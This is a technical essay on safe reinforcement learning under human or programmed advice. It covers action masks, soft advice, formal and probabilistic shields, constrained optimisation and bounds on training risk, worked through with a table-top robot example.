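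The formula is a valid policy gradient because the agent samples from a policy that is differentiable with respect to its parameters, as the policy gradient theorem (Sutton et al., 2000) requires. Intermittent advice causes no difficulty, since one can treat the current advice as part of the state. A teacher who reacts to the agent's progress is harder to account for. If the teacher helps less as the agent improves, the gradient is correct for the teacher's current behavior but ignores how that behavior will change.

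Directed policy gradient improves the advised policy, whose return comes from the agent and the adviser acting together. The agent may therefore learn, for instance, to avoid states where it would receive a harmful directive. The derivation does not guarantee that the learned policy performs well without the adviser.

### Huang and Ontañón's proof for masks

In complicated games, most actions are impossible at any given moment, so designers of game-playing agents use masks that make the agent sample only from the possible ones. They had been doing this for some time before Huang and Ontañón (2020) published the first proof that masking is compatible with policy gradient, in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*.

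The usual implementation replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before the softmax. In each state, masking therefore either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is too, and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. In Huang and Ontañón's worked example, the agent has four equally likely actions and gets a reward of 1. When it takes the first action, the ordinary gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is forbidden, the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

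The proof makes no assumption about where the mask comes from. It would hold equally for a mask that forbade the only safe action.

Huang and Ontañón also tested the faulty record described above, in which the agent samples from the masked policy but computes the update from the unmasked one. They trained agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, on maps of four sizes. With correct masking, agents solved the task on every map after 9 to 18 per cent of the training time. With the faulty update, they needed 12 to 49 per cent, with the largest map taking longest, and their policies changed far more between updates.

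Still, the faulty version did not collapse. On the smallest map it even earned the highest return, about 60 against 40, because the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. Huang and Ontañón used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), so this result seems to conflict with the remark by Plisnier and colleagues that even PPO diverges under a few outside directives.

An extra term in the faulty update may explain why learning in μRTS was unstable but successful. For a mask, log π_L(a) equals log π(a) + log Z, where Z is the total probability that the learned policy gives to the allowed actions. The faulty update is therefore the correct one plus R ∇ log Z, where ∇ log Z is the same for every allowed action. PPO replaces the return R with an advantage, which is roughly the return minus the average return from that state. If the estimate of that average is accurate, the advantages in each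 state average out to zero, and so does the extra term, which then adds noise without bias.

This cancellation fails when the teacher intervenes only occasionally. The average return in a state then mixes attempts with and without help, so the forced actions do not have an average advantage of zero. This may be why PPO failed for Plisnier and colleagues, but that is only a conjecture. Plain policy gradient does not subtract an average, so the cancellation does not occur there.

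Masking also outperformed penalties on the three larger maps. When Huang and Ontañón let the agent sample impossible actions and penalized it for them, its return never rose above 1, while masked agents reached 40. On the largest map, a random choice picks a usable unit only about three times in a thousand. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) later named masking as one of two essential techniques for playing the full game.

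### How soft advice slows learning

A single decision between two actions shows how long an agent takes to outweigh soft advice. The good action earns 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the expected return equals p, the advised probability of the good action. The gradient of the expected return with respect to the good action's preference is p(1 − p).

An agent with equal preferences and no advice has p = 0.5 and a gradient of 0.25. In their 2018 paper, Plisnier and colleagues consider the harmful advice (0.01, 0.99), which almost always favours the bad action. This advice lowers p to 0.01 and the gradient to 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The reverse, helpful advice (0.99, 0.01) raises p to 0.99 but also lowers the gradient to 0.0099.

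The two agents learn slowly for different reasons. Under bad advice, the agent tries the good action about once in a hundred decisions and then makes a large update. Under good advice, the agent almost always takes the good action, but each update is tiny because the advised policy already gives that action a high probability.

With a step size of 0.1, an unadvised agent needs about 540 average updates to choose the good action 99 per cent of the time. After the same number of updates, the three agents choose the good action with these probabilities:

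| Advice | With the adviser, at the start | With the adviser, after 540 updates | Without the adviser, after 540 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Bad | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Good | 99% | 99.5% | 68% |

Bad advice hurts performance while it lasts, but the agent ends up with a good policy because it had to learn a strong preference to overcome the advice. After roughly another 540 updates, the advised policy also reaches 99 per cent. With good advice, the agent's success rate drops from 99.5 to 68 per cent when the advice stops, even though every update was correct. A permanent directive would leave the learned policy at 50 per cent, where it began.

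This calculation leaves out the main benefit of good advice in longer tasks, where it leads the agent to rewards it would not have found. It also assumes the adviser speaks at every decision. If the adviser speaks only 5 per cent of the time, as in one of the 2018 experiments, the agent gets ordinary practice in the other 95 per cent. An adviser who intends to leave should therefore stay silent for part of the training, if silence isn't dangerous.

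Bad soft advice does not change which policy is best, because a large enough preference outweighs any fixed ratio of weights. If a mask or directive rules out the good action, the best policy is no longer available, and learning cannot recover the loss while that advice remains in force.

Plisnier and colleagues argue that learners with a fixed amount of random exploration cannot shed bad soft advice in the same way. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε. Multiplied by the harmful advice (0.01, 0.99), the probability of the bad action becomes

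0.99 ε / (0.01 + 0.98 ε)

For ε = 0.001, which they call unrealistically small, this is about 9 per cent (they write 10). For ε = 0.1, a common setting, it is 92 per cent. A policy gradient agent can keep reducing the learned probability of the bad action towards zero, and the advised probability then also goes to zero.

The argument depends on ε staying fixed. An engineer can shrink ε during training or set it to zero at the end, and the agent then ignores the bad soft advice. Policy gradient agents reduce their exploration automatically, but slowly. To take the bad action less than 1 per cent of the time under this advice, either kind of agent has to lower its own probability of choosing it to about one in ten thousand.

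### What "converges" means

Plisnier and colleagues describe their method as free of convergence problems. At its weakest, this means that each update points, on average, in the direction that improves the advised policy, and the derivation above supports that. Probabilistic logic shields come with a similar claim.

Each update contains random error, so learning may not converge even if the updates point in the right direction on average. The standard theory requires step sizes that shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Under this and some technical conditions, the parameters approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be the best policy, a local optimum, where every small change makes the policy worse, or a flat region.

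Stronger results exist for softmax policies that have a separate preference for each action in each state. Agarwal and colleagues proved that such an agent approaches the best possible policy if its step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8, as the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports. With γ = 0.99, the maximum step size is one eight-millionth. Mei and colleagues proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) that the gap to the best return shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

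These theorems rely on assumptions that the robot on the table does not meet. Episodes must have some chance of starting in every state, but the robot always starts in the same corner. The agent must also know the exact gradient, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) points out, whereas a real agent only estimates it from a limited number of episodes. Finally, the theorems assume a separate preference for each state, and a robot with a neural network does not have one for each of its infinitely many positions.

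Convergence can also be very slow. The 2023 survey describes problems in which softmax policy gradient needs exponential time to make substantial progress. This happens when the probability of the best action is close to zero, as it is at the start of training under bad soft advice.

Plisnier and colleagues (2019) leave the general case of soft advice unproved, writing that a full analysis is beyond their scope. They say that the combined gradient cannot be compared with the ordinary one, but that their experiments suggest it leads to a local optimum. In the simplest setting, however, the softmax form means that fixed soft advice only adds a constant, log π_H(a | s), to each preference. Adding a constant to a parameter does not affect the gradient steps that follow, so the agent learns exactly like an unadvised agent with different starting preferences, which are bad if the advice is bad.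 The theorem by Agarwal and colleagues holds for any starting preferences, so it also covers this agent if its other assumptions are met.

The argument does not hold when a neural network represents the policy, because the network may not be able to offset the advice in one state without changing its behaviour in others. It also fails when advice is intermittent, because the same learned policy has to work both with and without it. Both conditions are present in the experiments with directed policy gradient, so the evidence that the method reaches good policies there is empirical.

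### Suppressed actions and missing masks

An agent that learns without a mask lowers the probability of impossible or dangerous actions wherever it encounters them. Even when the gradient is correct, a neural network's shared parameters carry part of that reduction over to states the agent has not yet visited, where the same action may be necessary. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of a staircase at the end of a corridor. The action "descend" is useless at every step along the corridor, so the agent has almost stopped choosing it by the time it reaches the stairs. They count an action as valid if the agent can carry it out and it has no catastrophic result, so their analysis covers safety masks as well as the rules of a game.

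Their theorem concerns an action a that is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in a new state s*. The score of each action is a linear function of a list of features that describe the state, φ(s), and all n actions start with equal probability. Two conditions must hold throughout training:

1. In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one by some margin.
2. The features of s* overlap with the average features of the visited states, weighted by how strongly the agent pushes the action down in each.

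After T updates, the probability of the action in the new state is then at most

π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

Here K_T is the sum of the pushes that have carried over to s*. With 43 actions and K_T = 5, for example, the bound falls from 2.3 per cent to about 0.016 per cent.

The bound is exponential in the accumulated push, K_T. Each contribution to K_T is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so it shrinks as the action becomes rare there. The decline that Zabounidis and colleagues describe as exponential suppression over training is therefore exponential in the number of updates only while the contributions stay roughly constant. Engineers often add a bonus to the objective to keep the policy random, which puts a lower limit on the action's probability but also makes learning less efficient.

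A mask prevents the suppression because a blocked action's preference receives no update, as shown in the table of gradients, so no change carries over to other states.

Experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues support the mechanism. They trained PPO agents on Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. Without masks, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million. With masks, it remained between about 50 and 100 per cent. In a corridor task from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, the probability of opening a door fell from 9 per cent to below 0.1 per cent without masks.

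The final scores differ less than one would expect from these numbers. The largest of the three architectures scored 43.9 on Craftax without masks and 45.6 with them, and on an easier version of the game it scored slightly higher without masks. Suppression mainly delayed learning in these tests, because the agents eventually reached staircases often enough to recover.

Removing the masks after training had a much larger effect. Agents of all three architectures scored between 30 and 46 on Craftax with masks, but dropped to −0.9 without them. In the corridor task, scores fell from near 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Huang and Ontañón found a milder decline in μRTS, from 40 to between 17 and 34 depending on the map. In both cases the correctness proof held throughout training, but it applies to the masked policy. An agent that never gets an update for a blocked action is not trained to recognize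 when to avoid it.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested a remedy in which the network trains with the true masks while learning to predict which actions are valid. After training, its predictions replace the masks. The largest architecture then scored 43.2 on Craftax without the true masks, close to the 43.9 of an agent that had never used any. With the true masks still in place, it scored 48.8, better than with masking alone. The method needs correct validity labels during training, and Zabounidis and colleagues expect errors in those labels to make the predictions worse. For a safety mask, such an error could lead the network to allow a dangerous action after the adviser has gone.

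## Proofs about safety during exploration

Directed policy gradient has one hard safety guarantee: the agent never takes an action whose advice weight π_H(a | s) is zero. If the weight is zero, the product π_L(a | s) π_H(a | s) is also zero, and it stays zero when divided by the sum of the products over all actions. That sum is positive as long as some action has a positive weight, because the agent's softmax or sigmoid outputs are always above zero. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's parameters, so it covers an untrained network at its first step and a network whose training has gone badly wrong.

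The guarantee is about actions, whereas a fall is an outcome. Call an action safe if, whatever happens, it leads to a state from which the robot can still avoid every later fall. The robot then stays on the table throughout training under four conditions:

1. The adviser is active in every dangerous state that the robot can reach.
2. Every action the adviser allows is safe.
3. At least one safe action always remains.
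4. The advice arrives before the robot acts.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a state from which it can still avoid falling. In any such state, the adviser allows at least one action, and every allowed action leads to another such state, so the robot never falls, whatever it has learned.

These conditions are easy to meet on the simulated table. Turning is always safe because it changes only the robot's heading, and a backup policy needs only the robot's position and heading to block a forward move that would take it over the edge. A teacher who gives advice at only 5 per cent of decisions does not meet the conditions. An untrained robot that faces the edge from one step away drives off it with a probability of 33 per cent, and this teacher reduces that only to 32 per cent.

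If the adviser's position reading is ten steps old, the robot may be 0.05 units closer to the edge than the adviser believes. A designer can allow for this by making the backup policy take over 0.05 units earlier. With a delay of a hundred steps, however, the extra margin would be half a unit on every side, which covers the whole table, including the charger.

### Why soft advice is not a safeguard

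Suppose the adviser gives a dangerous action a small weight ε and every other action a weight of 1. If the learned policy gives the dangerous action a probability of π_L, the advised probability is

ε π_L / (ε π_L + 1 − π_L) = ε π_L / (1 − π_L (1 − ε))

As π_L approaches 1, the numerator and the denominator both approach ε, so the advised probability approaches 1. With ε = 0.01, it grows like this:

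| Learned probability of the dangerous action | Advised probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

An agent becomes this confident about a dangerous action if the action has a high average return. Suppose the robot can reach the charger by a shortcut along the edge or by a detour. On the shortcut, the robot docks nine times out of ten and otherwise falls, so the average return is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. The detour never fails but takes 22 more steps, which reduces its return from 100 to about 80 with γ = 0.99. Policy gradient therefore makes the shortcut more likely, and with enough training the learned preference outweighs any fixed ε.

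Plisnier and colleagues present the same property as a strength in their 2018 paper, because it lets a converged agent cancel misleading advice such as (0.01, 0.99). But the agent only compares returns, so it cannot distinguish a mistaken suggestion from a sound warning and can learn to override either.

Small risks also add up. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of falling each time it comes to the edge has a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once in a hundred visits.

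An adviser who can read the learned policy could hold the risk at a chosen level δ by setting ε = δ(1 − π_L) / (π_L(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.01 and π_L = 0.99, the weight ε is about 0.0001. But the advice then depends on the agent's parameters, and the gradient's derivation assumes that it doesn't.

### When advisers disagree

The product rule also works with several advisers. The agent multiplies its learned probabilities by each adviser's weights and rescales once at the end. Any adviser can therefore block an action by giving it a weight of zero.

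This suits safety rules, but the vetoes can rule out every action. One adviser may forbid driving forward because of the edge, another a left turn because of a cup, and a third a right turn because of somebody's hand. Each adviser forbids only one action, but together they rule out all three. A single directive can also leave no action if it conflicts with the backup policy. If a person orders the robot to drive forward with the weights (1, 0, 0) and the backup policy gives (0, 1, 1), the product is (0, 0, 0) and the agent has no action to sample.

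Plisnier and colleagues give no rule for such clashes in their 2019 paper. Their table task doesn't need one, because the backup policy issues directives near the edges and the heuristic issues them near the charger in the middle.

Elsewhere, the designer needs an order of precedence. A simple version goes as follows:

1. Start with the weights of the highest-ranked adviser, who must always allow at least one action.
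2. Multiply in the next adviser's weights if some action keeps a positive weight. Otherwise ignore that adviser for this step.
3. Continue down the list, and store the final weights as the advice for this step.

Any action to which the highest-ranked adviser gives zero probability keeps zero probability, so the hard guarantee holds if that adviser meets the four conditions. If the backup policy ranks first, the robot ignores the order to drive forward and chooses between the turns, but if the person ranks first, it follows the order and drives off the table.

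It also helps if the lower-ranked adviser names more than one action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions. Their shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and picks one of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. A person could give orders in the same form, for example "forward, otherwise left".

### Looking further than one step

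An action can look safe for one step and still leave no safe next move. This can't happen to the robot on the table, because it stops completely after every step. Suppose instead that the robot has momentum, so that after driving forward 0.005 units it slides another 0.005 units during the next step, whatever action it takes.

The robot is 0.007 units from the edge and facing it. An adviser who looks one step ahead sees that driving forward would leave it 0.002 units from the edge, still on the table, and allows the action. At the next step the robot slides over the edge whichever action it takes. The adviser now correctly gives all three actions a weight of zero, but this can't prevent the fall, because driving forward was already unsafe one step earlier.

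Formal shields solve this problem by planning ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues start from a specification in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events. In their main example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. One half of that rule reads

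G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every step" and each X means "one step later". So whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. In the tank's abstraction, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The abstraction need not contain exact probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen in the real environment.

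An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. It finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The standard procedure starts with all states that are not violations. It removes every state in which no action is guaranteed to keep the agent in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example with momentum, the algorithm removes the state in which the robot is 0.002 units from the edge and sliding. The shield then forbids driving forward at 0.007 units, because that action leads out of the winning region.

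For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A one-step check would allow opening it at 97 litres, since the tank would hold at most 99 a second later. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, during which the tank could overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the shield never allows a violation, and the proof is the induction given above for the robot. Every state in the winning region has an action that stays inside it, so the shield always has a safe action to allow. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove.

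Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield no longer has to block anything. A burst pipe that lets in 5 litres a second could therefore flood the tank without contradicting the theorem.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A shield that rules out all risk can leave an agent with no permitted actions. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, every action near a ledge carries some small chance of a fall, and a strict shield blocks them all. Designers therefore often limit the probability of a violation instead.

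When the limit on the probability of unsafe behavior is zero, a shield can make every policy safe without altering policies that were already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can do both in general when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

In their counterexample, a coin toss sends the robot to the left or right half of the table, where it can choose a fatal action or a harmless one. The limit on the probability of a fall is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side meets the limit, but one that takes it on both sides makes the robot fall every time. When the robot is on the left and about to take the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. Blocking the action would interfere with the safe policy that takes it only on the left, while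 allowing it on both sides would let the unsafe policy through.

A common shortcut is to judge each action separately and block it only if it raises the risk by more than a certain factor. Such shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk. Heck and colleagues show this with a chain of decisions that can be pictured as three slippery spots, each with a 10 per cent chance of a fall. The robot can avoid the first two but not the third. Crossing one avoidable spot raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent, and crossing both raises it to 27.1 per cent. If the limit is 20 per cent, either crossing is acceptable alone but not both, so a safe shield that permits either one must keep a record of whether the robot has already made the other.

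Heck and colleagues offer several compromises:

- A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in every situation that did not occur. It keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a strict shield allows.
- An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those situations. It never interferes with a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit.
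- An online shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode it adds choices that the agent wanted to make, provided that the worst-case risk stays within the limit.

The online shield must be updated only at the end of an episode. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it at every step can allow unsafe policies, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

Any risk limit above zero permits some violations. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 learned to cross a slippery grid with lava, with a few violations during training. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations until the end of training.

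These shields also require the probability of each outcome of each action, which an agent in a new environment usually doesn't have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities from samples and builds the shield for the worst values still plausible. The guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the samples accumulate. On a physical robot, though, gathering the samples is itself exploration and also needs to be made safe.

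*RECREG* (2026) shows the same trade-off within one method. One mode guarantees safety from the start of training but assumes full knowledge of the transition probabilities. Another mode needs no model. It learns to estimate the danger from experience and guarantees that the estimates converge.

### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang, Marra and colleagues introduced probabilistic logic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. These shields need much less knowledge but give weaker guarantees. They apply the product rule with P(safe | s, a), the probability that an action is safe, as the advice weight. The logic program that calculates this probability only has to model the parts of the environment that matter for safety. One of its rules might be that accelerating with an obstacle in front causes a crash with a probability of 0.9.

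The main theorem is that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the learned policy in every state. Write p for the safety probability of an action, and E for the average over actions drawn from the learned policy. The learned policy is safe with probability E[p]. Under the shielded policy, each action's probability is multiplied by p and divided by E[p], so the shielded policy is safe with probability E[p²] / E[p]. The variance of p is E[p²] − E[p]², which is never negative, and therefore

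E[p²] / E[p] ≥ E[p]

The difference between the two sides is the variance of p divided by its average. The shield therefore helps most when the actions differ greatly in safety and not at all when they are equally dangerous.

Suppose driving forward is safe with probability 0.1, both turns are certainly safe, and the learned policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then E[p] is 0.55 and E[p²] is 0.505, so the shield raises the probability of a safe action from 55 to 92 per cent. If the agent has learned to drive forward with probability 0.98 and make each turn with probability 0.01, the shield raises it only from 12 to 25 per cent. The theorem holds in both cases because it guarantees only an improvement in the probability of a safe action. The safety probability that the program assigns to an action acts as soft advice unless it is zero.

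The theorem also compares the two policies one state at a time, but over a whole episode they visit different states. A shield that steers the robot away from a spot with a 1 per cent risk may send it along a ledge where every action has a 10 per cent risk, and the robot may then fall more often than without the shield.

Yang and colleagues add a second term to the learning rule to deal with the remaining risk. The shielded gradient alone can reinforce a dangerous action that happened to turn out well. They therefore define a safety loss for each state,

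L = −log P_π⁺(safe | s)

where P_π⁺(safe | s) is the probability that the shielded policy, π⁺, acts safely. The loss is 0 for a completely safe policy, about 0.09 at 92 per cent and about 1.4 at 25 per cent. The agent maximises its return minus α times this loss. (The published formula for the combined gradient appears to have the wrong sign in front of the safety term, since following it literally would increase the loss.) The program calculates the safety of every available action, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

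The coefficient α sets the weight of safety relative to return. With α = 0, the agent uses only the shielded gradient. Values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best in the tests.

Yang and colleagues also claim that training converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in all states. They argue that the update then has the form the policy gradient theorem requires. As with directed policy gradient, this shows only that the updates point in the right direction on average, not that the agent reaches an optimum.

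Perfect safety information also turns the shield into a mask, because every action is then safe with probability 0 or 1. The shielded policy is certainly safe, so the safety loss and its gradient are zero. The agent therefore learns nothing from this loss about the actions that the mask blocks, and any optimum it reaches is an optimum for the agent and the shield together.

Perfect sensors are not enough to provide this information. In tests with perfect sensors, violations disappeared only in a game with stationary fires and predictable moves. They persisted when the environment included moving ghosts, random slips or a car with inertia.

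### Shielding several steps at once

A logic program can look further ahead if it includes rules about future steps, but the number of sensors and the evaluation time rise steeply. In a version of Pac-Man, Yang and colleagues needed 4 sensors and 0.01 seconds per evaluation to look one step ahead. Three steps took 24 sensors and 0.66 seconds and reduced violations by about 30 per cent. Four steps took 40 sensors and 27 seconds, which is far too slow for an agent that has to make hundreds of thousands of decisions.

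Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues propose a way to look ahead with less computation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. Their agent chooses among *options*, fixed manoeuvres that last several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". Each option has its own rule for choosing actions and a probability β(s′) of ending when it reaches state s′. The shield applies the product rule to options instead of single actions, so the agent needs the probability that a whole manoeuvre is safe.

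If the risks at the individual steps are independent once the route is known, the probability that a particular run of the option is safe is the product of its step-by-step safety probabilities. Twenty steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 give about 0.82, for example. The safety of the option is the average of this product over all the ways the option can unfold. It satisfies a recursive equation:

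P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(safe | s′, o)) ]

An option is safe if its first step is safe and it then either ends or continues safely from the next state. Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation expressing this condition has exactly one solution if no option lasts longer than a fixed number of steps, N. Repeated substitution reaches the solution from any initial guess in at most N rounds, because every run of the option has ended by then.

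Calculating the average exactly would require a model of the environment, so the agent instead learns a *safety critic*, a table or neural network that estimates the safety of each option in each state. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for the previous state towards the value that the equation gives for the observed next state. The one-step safety probability comes from the logic program, which runs anyway. An option's safety doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it, so experience collected under any policy over options can train the critic in advance.

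Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town, with correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. The agent had to cross the town without running into the pedestrians who appeared near a school in about half the episodes. The results are averages over ten runs of 500,000 steps each. The larger of the two maps, at 43 by 43 cells, also had a military zone that forced the agent to take a long detour. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous action with a probability of 30 per cent, to simulate inertia.

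The reductions in violations during training were as follows:

| Compared with | Map | Critic trained in advance | Critic trained during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options without a shield | Large | Near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Options with a limit on average cost | Large | Near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Options with a limit on average cost | Inertia | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Options with penalties in the reward | Inertia | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
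| One-step logic shield | Inertia | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The comparison with the one-step shield is the most informative, because both agents used the same safety rules and both learned to reach the goal. A one-step shield reacts when a pedestrian is in the next cell, and by then inertia may carry the agent forward. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so the two methods can't be compared there.

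These results do not restore the hard guarantee. The neural critic's output is always above zero, so option shielding gives only soft advice, which a sufficiently confident agent can override. A critic that learns during training also offers little protection at first. In the tabular version, every option starts with an estimate of 0.5, and equal weights have the same effect as no advice. Training the critic in advance avoids this problem but requires experience, which is easy to collect in a simulator but may be dangerous to collect with a physical robot.

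### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the safety requirement into the objective instead of blocking actions:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the return, d is the limit, and the cost C might be 1 for an episode with a fall and 0 otherwise. Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a well-known method of this kind.

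The limit applies to an average, so it permits violations and may even encourage them. For example, the robot can choose between a shortcut, with a return of 85 and a 10 per cent chance of falling, and a detour, with a return of 80 and no risk. If the designer allows falls in 5 per cent of episodes, the best policy takes the shortcut half the time. Its average return is 82.5, and it uses the whole allowance, with about fifty falls in a thousand episodes.

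A common way to solve such problems is the primal-dual method. It charges the agent a price λ for each unit of cost, so the agent maximises R − λC. After each round the method adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

where η is a step size and C is the average cost in that round. If the agent falls too often, the price goes up, and if it falls less often than the limit allows, the price comes down.

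The penalty weight λ usually starts at or near zero, and the method raises it only after the robot has fallen. In the example, the shortcut is better while λ is below 50, and the detour is better once λ is above 50. Later in training, an agent that always picks the better route therefore switches back and forth between the shortcut, where it falls in 10 per cent of episodes, and the detour, where it never falls. Neither policy has the intended fall rate of 5 per cent, although the average over many rounds comes close to it.

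For this reason, the usual theorems about primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, not to the last one. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call such a mixture impractical. Their version adds a term that rewards randomness in the policy and another that stabilises the Lagrange multiplier, and they prove that the last policy itself converges. This is a clear improvement for anyone who wants to deploy the final policy, but the theorem does not limit the number of falls during training.

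The tests in LogiCity show how large that number can be. Ascari and colleagues used a primal-dual method as one of their comparisons and tried various settings. With a cost limit of zero on the large map, the averages over three runs were:

| Step size for the price | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

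A run that solved the task had a return of about 0.61, so the returns in the two middle rows are consistent with two and one successful runs out of three, respectively. With a limit of zero, the penalty for violations can rise after a violation but never falls. A large step size therefore soon makes the agent too cautious to reach the goal. Even the most cautious setting had 206 violations, although the limit nominally allowed none.

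## Guarantees when the human errs or has to be asked

A supervisor who catches 99 per cent of dangerous moments will almost certainly fail to prevent an accident in a long training run. A moment is dangerous if the robot will fall unless the supervisor stops it. If each catch is independent of the others, the chance of getting through 1,000 such moments without an accident is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the supervisor catches 99.9 per cent, the chance is about 0.37. For a 99 per cent chance of no accident, the supervisor can miss only about one dangerous moment in 100,000.

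People's mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose a supervisor misses 0.1 per cent of the first 500 dangerous moments and, once tired, 1.9 per cent of the next 500. A test during the first half would suggest a 37 per cent chance of an accident-free run, but the true chance is again about 0.00004. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, warn that frequent requests can exhaust a human expert and lead to wrong or late feedback.

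Misses can also cluster in one place. For example, a supervisor who can't see one corner of the table misses every dangerous moment there. If 1 per cent of dangerous moments occur in that corner, the supervisor still misses ten in 1,000 on average, but a robot that never visits the corner has no accidents and one that learns a route through it may have hundreds. A second supervisor with independent lapses would cut the miss rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and raise the chance of an accident-free run to about 90 per cent. A second supervisor who sits next to the first and has the same blind corner wouldn't provide this gain.

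### A guardian who can also be wrong

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, proved an upper bound on training risk that allows for a fallible supervisor. Their guardian consists of an expert policy, E, and a switch. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the switch computes E(a | s), the probability that the expert would take that action in that state. If this probability is at least the confidence level η, the guardian lets the action through. Otherwise it replaces the action with one sampled from E.

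Suppose the robot is at the edge, the expert gives driving forward a probability of 0.01, turning left 0.70 and turning right 0.29, and η is 0.05. The guardian accepts either turn. If the robot proposes driving forward, the expert takes over, but has a 1 per cent chance of driving the robot off the edge.

The theorem is

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)]

with these symbols:

- V is the expected number of unsafe steps under the guardian, with later steps discounted by γ.
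- ε is an upper limit, valid in every state, on the probability that the expert's own action is unsafe.
- η is the confidence level, so a higher η means less tolerance for disagreement with the expert.
- K is the size of the largest set of actions that the guardian accepts in any state. For a robot with three separate actions, K is at most 3.

Peng and colleagues call V a cumulative probability of failure, but it can exceed 1. With γ = 0.99, the value they used, it can reach 100.

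The proof compares the guarded agent with the expert acting alone, whose discounted count is at most ε/(1 − γ). Takeovers add nothing to this, because the expert then acts as it always would. An accepted action can add risk by being unsafe itself or by leading to a state where even the expert is more likely to fail. The term with 1/η covers the unsafe actions that the guardian accepts. The expert takes each of these with probability at least η, and all of them together with probability at most ε, so there are at most ε/η of them. The term with K covers the states where the expert is more likely to fail.

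### What the bound is worth

With ε = 0.001, η = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and three actions, the limit is 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 297), or 31.8. An episode on the table ends with the first fall, so a limit of 31.8 falls per episode is uninformative. The expert's error rate would have to be under about 0.00003 to bring the limit below 1.

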